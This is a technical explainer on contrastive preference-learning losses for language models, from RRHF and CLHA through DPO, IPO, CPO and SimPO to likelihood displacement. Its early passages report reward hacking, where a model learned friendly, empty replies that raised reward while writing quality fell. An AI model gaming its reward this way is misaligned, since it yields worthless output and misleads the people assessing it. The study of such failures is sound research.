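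Reward alone can hide a decline in the quality of a model's writing. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, removing the fine-tuning term raised the reward from 62.96 to 67.20 but lowered BLEU from 12.05 to 6.94. BLEU is a crude measure, since a good response needn't share words with the reference, but a drop that large alongside a rising reward suggests that the model was learning to increase its reward in ways that made its writing worse.

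The fine-tuning term also failed to keep the responses sensible when Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF on fresh samples, which the current model wrote every 32 steps and the reward model ranked. The average reward rose sharply to 0.34, but the model had learned to produce friendly, empty replies full of thanks and offers of help. Adding a KL penalty restored sensible text with an average reward of −0.86, still better than the −1.03 of ordinary RRHF. The penalty requires a reference model, though, so RRHF saves memory only if it uses responses collected before training.

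### CLHA

CLHA, or Contrastive Learning Framework for Human Alignment, combines several of these ideas. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CLHA*, trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, as Song and colleagues had done. The score is the average log-probability per token. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the intended ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;s_j-s_i+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

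This is a hinge loss on every pair of responses, with BRIO's target margin, which grows with the difference in rank. Each response must score at least $\lambda$ higher than the one ranked just below it, $2\lambda$ higher than the next, and so on. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and three responses, ranked from best to worst, score −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5, every margin exceeds its target and the loss is zero. If the middle response scored −1.05 instead, the best response would score only 0.05 higher, which is 0.05 short of the target, so the loss would be 0.05.

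The formula in *CLHA* reverses the two scores, so it penalises the model for scoring the preferred response higher. This is almost certainly a misprint, since a model trained that way would learn to favour rejected responses. The mistake may have come from adapting RRHF's formula, which subtracts the scores in the same order but uses the first index for the worse response. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025), which uses BRIO's loss in work on formal logic, gives it with the signs as above.

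The growing margin has no effect on the original HH-RLHF data, because with two responses there is only one possible distance in rank. With more responses, using it means assuming that quality falls by about the same amount from each rank to the next. That can be wrong, for example when the top two responses are equally good and the third is terrible. *BRIDO* describes an alternative with a target proportional to the difference in the scores used to rank the responses.

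CLHA also rescores the responses with a reward model to find noisy examples, and adjusts training accordingly. Its fine-tuning term applies only to preferred responses with a positive reward, whereas RRHF imitates the best available response even if all of them are bad. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response is sometimes just the better of two poor ones, so imitating it can do harm.

The cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so training a reward model on comparisons alone does not ensure that zero separates good responses from bad ones. The filter could therefore be stricter for some prompts than for others.

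### How much the loss contributes

Fang and colleagues, like Song and colleagues before them, used one reward model in training and a different one for evaluation. They trained on the original pairs and then on the same pairs with a ChatGPT response added for each prompt. The table compares their CLHA scores with results for other methods on the same model and data. The DPO and supervised figures come from Song and colleagues.

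| Method | Original pairs | ChatGPT response added | Gain from added response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best response | 48.83 | 63.83 | 15.00 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 58.65 | 9.72 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 63.12 | 10.87 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 64.10 | 11.35 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 67.97 | 12.62 |
| CLHA | 57.72 | 68.30 | 10.58 |

CLHA has the highest score in both columns, and Fang and colleagues report that human judges also preferred it to PRO. Its reward score is 2.37 points higher than PRO's on the original pairs, but only 0.33 points higher when the data include ChatGPT's responses. ChatGPT itself scores 68.48 on this test, which may have limited how high both methods could score when trained to imitate it.

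The comparison with other methods is weaker than it looks in the table. *CLHA* has no DPO baseline of its own. Its scores are higher than Song and colleagues' DPO results by 5.0 points on the original pairs and 4.2 with the added response, but those DPO results come from a single configuration in a paper that proposed a rival method. The RLHF baseline is suspiciously weak. It beats supervised fine-tuning by only 0.1 points on the original pairs, whereas Stiennon and colleagues found a large advantage for human feedback in summarisation. When Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with their own PPO baseline on HH-RLHF, people had no clear preference, with RRHF winning 27% of comparisons, losing 25% and tying the rest.

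CLHA uses one reward model in training and another in evaluation, but both are OpenAssistant models built on Pythia, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. Using separate models prevents quirks specific to the training model from inflating CLHA's scores. However, two models from the same family probably share some mistakes, so a response could score well on both for reasons that people wouldn't endorse.

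Song and colleagues' tests of PRO show how much results can depend on the judge. They compared PRO's responses with the preferred ones in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 favoured PRO by 55% to 41%. Human annotators called 56% of comparisons a tie, and favoured PRO in 22.5% and the dataset in 21.25%. Song and colleagues read both results as significantly favouring PRO, but the human result is nearly even. The samples seem to have been small, since every human percentage for the four parts of the dataset is a multiple of five.

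The added data make a much bigger difference than the choice of contrastive loss. CLHA gains 10.58 points from the ChatGPT responses, more than four times its lead over PRO on the original pairs. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no contrastive loss, gains 15 points. It relies on a reward model to choose the best response for each prompt, so some of that gain comes from selection.

Yuan and colleagues found the same dependence on data. They trained LLaMA, Alpaca and a further fine-tuned version of Alpaca on only the two responses the dataset provides for each prompt. All three reached an average reward of −1.31, which was an improvement for LLaMA (from −1.89) and the further fine-tuned Alpaca (from −1.46) but a decline for Alpaca (from −1.18). Across their experiments with fixed samples, the trained model's average reward was usually close to the average reward of the best training response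 for each prompt. They concluded that RRHF trains a model to imitate the best of the responses it is given.

Bad responses can still be useful for contrast. When Song and colleagues extended the rankings to four responses, they got better results by adding one from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, than by adding two from Alpaca. But good responses can make up for the lack of a contrastive loss. With one Alpaca response added per prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the best of the three scored 57.66, almost the same as CLHA on the original pairs.

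## Direct preference optimisation as a contrastive loss

The ranking losses above score a response by its log-probability and need a fine-tuning term to keep the preferred response likely. DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since preference training began. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score from RLHF's KL-penalised objective, whereas most of the ranking losses have no such link to RLHF.

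### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. Because the prompt stays the same throughout, the formulas in this derivation shorten $\pi(y\mid x)$ to $\pi(y)$ and $r(x,y)$ to $r(y)$. The KL divergence is an average over the model's own responses, so the whole objective is a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

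Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then brings the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, but the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a distribution:

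$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, the optimum is $\pi^*$.

Suppose only three responses are possible, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta=0.1$, the third response gets more than 99.99% of the probability.

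A real model has far too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, so this formula can't be used directly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that uses only the two models' probabilities. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, and fitting it by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

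$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards at the optimum are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards minus $\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model, and that exactly one function in each such group can be written as an implicit reward. Using this form therefore doesn't restrict which preferences or optimal models can be represented.

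### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum if:

- Both fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, with the same reference model and $\beta$. If people choose in some other way, the methods can still agree with each other, but their shared optimum may not be what people want.
- The reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Language models normally do.
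- The trained model can represent any distribution over responses, and the reward model any reward. Real networks can't, and the two may fall short in different ways.
- The comparisons determine the reward of every possible response, up to a constant for each prompt.
- Both kinds of training reach their optimum.

The fourth condition fails for any real dataset, which covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) therefore claims only that the model RLHF aims for is among the solutions to the DPO problem. There can be many others. The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so halving both and moving the lost probability to responses that appear in no pair would leave the loss unchanged. RLHF samples from the model during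 training, so its reward and KL penalty would change.

People also often train on public comparisons of responses written by a model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the data.

### One pair, and the gradient

Here is one pair before and after training, with $\beta=0.1$:

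| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before (reference) | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability after | −38 | −45 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693.

The loss has fallen by only about a third, but the model has gone from being about 7 times as likely to write the preferred response as the rejected one to being about 1,100 times as likely. Based on the implicit rewards, this change corresponds to a prediction that only 62% of people would choose the preferred response.

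DPO measures improvement over the reference model, so a low loss doesn't mean the model ranks the two responses correctly. If the log-probabilities had started at −50 for the preferred response and −40 for the rejected one, the same changes would have brought them to −48 and −43. The loss would again be 0.474, but the rejected response would still be about 150 times as likely as the preferred one.

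The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)-\hat r(x,y^+)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The sigmoid is the weight on the pair, which, as with any logistic loss, is larger for pairs the model ranks worse. In the example it falls from 0.5 to 0.38. (The appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper prints the two rewards in the opposite order, which would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The main text has them the right way round.)

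Rafailov and colleagues also tested a method that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. It could cause the model to produce degenerate text. The log-probability of a rejected response has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps lowering it just as strongly even when the model almost never writes that response.

### What beta does

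In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it converts changes in log-probability into reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference because a smaller change is enough to fit people's preferences. For example, predicting that 73% of people prefer one response to another requires a reward margin of 1. To reach that margin, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must change from its value under the reference model by a factor of about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$, but only 7.4 with $\beta=0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

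In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert describes $\beta$ as setting the KL distance explicitly. This is only loosely true even at the ideal optimum, since larger differences in reward also move the model further from the reference model. It is less true on real data, where most pairs have a single label and the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. How far the model moves then also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Lambert recalls that DPO became popular only after people worked out suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates.

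### IPO: a squared loss

Azar and colleagues designed IPO in 2023 to deal with this unlimited growth. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that an unbounded implicit reward can outweigh the KL penalty. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues also thought that doing without a separate reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

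IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward with a probability. Let $p(y)$ be the chance that people prefer $y$ to a response drawn from some fixed model. The derivation of the optimum works as before, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the resulting difference between two log-ratios:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{p(y_1)-p(y_2)}{\tau}$$

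Because $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side can never exceed $1/\tau$. Writing $h$ for the same difference in the model being trained, with the preferred response first, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

This is the squared loss $(m-1)^2$ from earlier, with $\beta=2\tau$. Each vote pulls $h$ towards $1/(2\tau)$ in favour of the chosen response, so conflicting votes partly cancel. If 73% of votes favour one response and 27% the other, the loss is lowest at $h=0.46/(2\tau)$.

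However, if the data have only one vote per pair, every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs nearly equal in quality and weakens it for pairs far apart. With $\tau=0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5. The pair in the table has already reached it, so its IPO loss is zero, while DPO would keep pushing the two responses apart.

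IPO also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites IPO's target for the log-probability gap between the two responses as the reference model's gap plus a constant. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that constant, a model with zero loss will still favour it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without keeping either one close to its reference value. In the example, final log-probabilities of −48 and −55 would also give a loss of zero, although the model would have become far less likely to write either response.

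### Contrastive Preference Optimization: no reference model

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) finds that human translations, the usual training target in machine translation, are often not the best available. Two automatic evaluators compared them with translations by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. The evaluators preferred ALMA's translations in 73% and 60% of cases when translating into English, but in only 42% and 35% when translating from English into other languages.

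For each source sentence, they therefore collected a human translation, one from ALMA and one from GPT-4. The evaluators' highest-scoring translation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They then trained ALMA with the following loss, known as CPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

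The first part is DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability and so cancels out. In the worked example, this part of the loss starts at 0.598 instead of 0.693 because the preferred response was already more likely than the rejected one. It then falls to 0.403. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response.

Xu and colleagues justify dropping the reference model by proving that the first part of the CPO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. But their proof uses an ideal reference model that already matches the preferred translations, whereas DPO normally uses the model from before training. The proof therefore doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO as people normally use it.

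Training used about 22,000 pairs and updated only 0.1% of the model's weights. For translation from English, one evaluator's average score across five languages was 92.76 for the original ALMA, 92.54 after fine-tuning on the preferred translations, 92.25 after DPO and 94.05 after CPO. The evaluator's scores were also used to help choose the training pairs, so they could be biased. In a smaller but independent test, four bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from Chinese to English, and the average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

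The fine-tuning term probably accounts for much of CPO's lead over DPO. Removing either part of CPO's loss made the results worse, and adding the fine-tuning term to ordinary DPO improved it significantly. Comparing CPO with plain DPO is therefore not a fair test of dropping the reference model, because CPO also adds the fine-tuning term.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO has neither a reference model nor a fine-tuning term. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score responses by average log-probability per token, as RRHF does, and subtract a target $\gamma$ from the margin:

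$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

SimPO recommends a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. Its $\beta$ is much larger than DPO's because averages per token are much smaller than totals.

Response length strongly affects this loss. If both responses in the worked example have 20 tokens, their averages after training are −1.9 and −2.25, and with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ the loss is 0.85. If the rejected response has 30 tokens instead, its average is −1.5, which is higher than the preferred response's, and the loss rises to 1.95. The DPO loss is 0.474 in both cases.

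Meng and colleagues argue that training should use the average log-probability per token because generation roughly follows it. In almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. This mismatch would matter for a search procedure that ranks finished responses by their average, but it matters less for ordinary sampling, where the chance of generating a response depends on its total log-probability.

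In SimPO's tests, using the average log-probability worked better than using the total. The win rate was the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred a model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo itself, after a correction for length. For Mistral 7B, first fine-tuned on a public set of conversations, SimPO's win rate was 21.5%. Using total log-probability lowered it to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive answers. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead lowered it to 16.8%.

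The loss keeps pushing a pair's margin up after it reaches $\gamma$, whereas IPO's stops at its target. A pair whose margin equals $\gamma$ still has half the maximum weight. As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the model ranked more of the held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, so better ranking doesn't always mean better writing.

They compared SimPO with the other losses on two model families. The "instruct" models had already been through their developers' own instruction training. These are the length-corrected win rates, in per cent:

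| Loss | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO won in all four settings, and Meng and colleagues report tuning every method carefully. But they tested their own method on small models from 2023 and 2024, with another language model as the judge. The ranking also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, CPO beat SimPO for Mistral 7B Instruct by 22.6% to 21.0%, perhaps because its answers were about 50% longer and the benchmark didn't correct for length. IPO also beat DPO on Arena-Hard for Llama 3 8B, by 17.8% to 15.9%. CPO's strong results in translation didn't carry over to general instructions.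 Lambert judges that the choice among such losses matters far less than the starting model and the data.

Dropping the reference model also saves less than it first appears to. Meng and colleagues found that, for Llama 3 8B, SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with DPO, whereas Xu and colleagues say that DPO needs twice the memory and processing time. The reference model only has to compute log-probabilities, while the trained model also needs gradients and updates. One can also compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model before training starts.

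SimPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't explicitly limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the model still stayed reasonably close, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. They acknowledge that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

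### Contrastive Preference Learning: many steps

All of these losses treat a response as one action. Hejna and colleagues' Contrastive Preference Learning handles behaviour over many steps, where an agent sees a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ at each time $t$. It uses the earlier assumption that people judge each action by its regret, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available.

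This assumption makes the mathematics simpler. The advantage $A^*(s,a)$ of an action is the negative of its regret. If the objective adds a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied, with strength $\alpha$, then the optimal policy satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a logistic loss on the margin between two stretches of behaviour, each with the score

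$$s=\sum_t \eta^t\,\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0.9$, and the agent's log-probabilities are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.1 for the actions in the preferred stretch and −0.2, −1.5 and −0.9 for those in the rejected one. The scores are −0.73 and −2.28, and the loss is 0.19. Training needs no reward model, value function or reinforcement learning.

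DPO is the special case with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from the reference model turns the score into $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward. The constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ in DPO's derivation is the maximum of the KL-penalised objective for the prompt $x$. Subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage, so DPO's implicit reward is a measure of regret.

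Over many steps, the two assumptions about people can lead to different predictions because two stretches of behaviour can end in different places. Hejna and colleagues ran their experiments in robotics-style control, where such differences are common, and their results don't show how well the method would train a language model.

Comparing two complete responses to the same prompt by regret gives the same result as comparing them by total reward, provided later tokens aren't discounted. A complete response's total regret is the best value achievable from the prompt minus the reward the response earned, and that best value is the same for both responses. The choice between regret and reward would matter when comparing unfinished work, such as the first few steps of two attempts at a long task.

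## Why the preferred response can lose probability

The earlier DPO pair had $\beta=0.1$ and reference log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred response and −42 for the rejected one. If training instead moves the model's log-probabilities to −45 and −60, the implicit rewards become −0.5 and −1.8, so the margin is 1.3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.241. This loss is lower than in the earlier example, where the preferred response gained probability, even though the model is now about 148 times less likely to write that response than it was before training.

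The preferred responses can become less likely even as the loss improves, which *Unintentional Unalignment* calls likelihood displacement. Several research groups had already seen this during DPO training.

Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must gain whatever probability the pair loses. That amount is tiny, since a log-probability of −40, for example, is a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. But updating the network's weights also changes the probabilities of very many responses that resemble the pair, and together these can make up most of what the model writes.

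### Where the probability goes

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as the same answer in other words. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this case benign, and calls displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses.

In the paper's simplest experiment, the prompt contains a statement and the model answers with one token saying whether it agrees. The team first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

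| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. The last row has the biggest fall but is the least worrying, because the model still outputs "yes".

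Researchers had previously attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the responses or the fine-tuning before DPO. None of these can be necessary for the drop, because it occurred when models were trained on a single example with one token per response. It also occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning and when IPO replaced DPO.

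DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is used to make the model refuse more. One experiment tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out requests. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because refusing was the only thing the training rewarded. The drops occurred even though the models had written the responses themselves.

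Mathematics carries a similar risk. Changing one digit makes a correct solution wrong but leaves the text almost the same, so probability that shifts to similar responses is more likely to end up on errors than in ordinary conversation. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* reports that a loss designed to prevent displacement clearly beat DPO in mathematics and coding. This result is consistent with that explanation, although a better score alone doesn't show where the probability had gone.

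In general instruction-following, displacement may often be benign, given how well DPO has worked there. It can also be benign in speech models. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained the speech model CosyVoice to prefer a stronger model's speech to its own. With DPO, the log-probability of the stronger model's speech fell by an average of 0.318 per token, yet the word error rate improved from 3.87% to 3.27%. When the preferred speech came from human recordings instead, a similar fall of 0.348 came with a worse error rate, 4.59%. With a different loss and a second speech model, the log-probability of the preferred speech rose by 0.138 per token, but the error rate on the same test set also rose, from 9.50% to 11.78%. These are single estimates without error bars. Benign displacement is also probably easier in speech than in text, because many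 sequences of speech tokens can correspond to the same sentence. Still, the preferred response's probability is at best a warning sign, and one has to look at what the model produces.

### Unequal gradients

One explanation starts from the slope of the DPO loss with respect to each probability. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, restate it from earlier work by Yan and colleagues:

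$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y^-)}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y^+)}\right|=\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}$$

In the example, with log-probabilities of −45 and −60, the slope for the rejected response is about 3.3 million times as steep. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its slope grows without limit, while the preferred response's slope shrinks to zero. According to this argument, training then works almost entirely by lowering the rejected response's probability. Because the two responses share many tokens, the preferred response's probability falls too.

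The formula is correct, but it doesn't describe how a network learns, because training adjusts weights rather than probabilities. When a probability is close to zero, changing the weights hardly moves it, because $\nabla_\theta\pi=\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$. The tiny factor $\pi$ exactly cancels the huge slope. With respect to log-probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite, at −0.021 and +0.021 in the example. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the DPO gradient in this symmetric form and still find displacement in models that handle images and text. So whatever lowers the probability of both responses must come from how the network connects them.

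### Overlapping gradients

Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. DPO moves the weights along $g^+-g^-$, so a small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\propto\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-)\propto g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2$$

The preferred response loses probability whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^->\|g^+\|^2$. Suppose $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The preferred log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 units and the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8, which lowers the loss even though both responses become less likely. Researchers call this coupling between the two log-probabilities gradient entanglement.

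The preferred response can lose probability only if the gradients point in similar directions and $g^-$ is longer than $g^+$. The argument from unequal gradients is therefore partly right, but the relevant inequality is between the gradients with respect to the weights. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO probably makes the problem worse, since a response to which the model already assigns high probability tends to have a small gradient.

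Without overlap, the preferred answer's probability would always go up. If a model had a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, DPO would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest unchanged.

Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to shared tokens, such as the correct name of an object that appears in both descriptions of a picture. However, if two responses begin with the same words, those words have the same log-probability in both and cancel out of the DPO margin. When a word appears in both responses after they diverge, training pushes its probability up in the preferred response and down in the rejected one. If the network represents the two contexts similarly, each push will also affect the word's probability in the other context.

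### How "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

To choose the next token, a language model computes an internal vector from the text so far and takes its dot product with a vector for each possible token. A softmax turns the results into probabilities. In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the first number roughly measures agreement, and the internal vector starts at (−1, 4). To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the internal vector in the direction (1, 0.5), which is the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

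| Token | Vector | Probability at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.090 | 0.475 | 0.878 |
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.665 | 0.475 | 0.119 |
| Never | (−2, 0.5) | 0.245 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

Training raises "No" from 2.7 to 33 times as likely as "Never", which reduces the loss. But in this geometry "Never" lies further from "Yes" than "No" does, in the same direction, so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes".

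*Unintentional Unalignment* proves that real models follow the same logic when training can adjust the internal vectors freely, which is a simplification. The preferred token falls faster the more its vector overlaps with the rejected token's, and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with the difference between the two. For whole responses, the paper derives a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

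$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\;\sum_k h_k^-\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^+\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the internal vector from which the model predicts the $k$th token. The score has the same form as the overlap condition, and one pass over the data is enough to compute it.

To test it, the team ranked every pair in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses graded by GPT-4, by CHES score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses gained probability in groups with low scores, but lost more and more probability as the scores rose.

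*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) had suggested that displacement comes from pairs that differ by only a few edits. Edit distance didn't predict displacement in these tests, which counts against it as a general explanation. Near-identical pairs could still be risky, because UltraFeedback's responses come from various models and few are likely to be near-copies. Two solutions to a mathematics problem, by contrast, might differ in a single step.

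Length may account for some of the CHES score's success. Nearly all the dot products between internal vectors are positive, so a pair scores higher when the rejected response is longer, and a longer rejected response also has more tokens whose probability training tries to lower. The refusal experiment used a length-corrected score, which still ranked pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, as riskier than pairs with one of each. Refusal rates dropped after training on only pairs of refusals or only pairs of non-refusals.

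### The squeezing effect

The preferred response can also lose probability when training pushes down tokens that already have low probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, each with its own adjustable score, and gradient descent lowers the log-probability of the last one. Because the softmax ties the probabilities together, the gradient also raises each of the other scores in proportion to that token's current probability. After a step of size 2, the probabilities are 0.786, 0.163, 0.048 and 0.003. The most likely token has gained far more than the 0.05 that the fourth token started with, and the second and third tokens have lost probability although the step targeted only the fourth. Researchers call this the squeezing effect.

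Pushing a rejected token's probability down tends to raise the probability of the model's most likely continuation. DPO cancels this effect when the preferred and rejected tokens compete at the same position, because it also pushes the preferred token up. But most positions in two long responses come after the texts diverge, where training lowers each rejected token without raising a preferred alternative in the same context. The most likely continuation therefore gains probability. Because the model uses the same weights for both responses, this shift can carry over to the preferred response and lower its probability if its wording was never the most likely.

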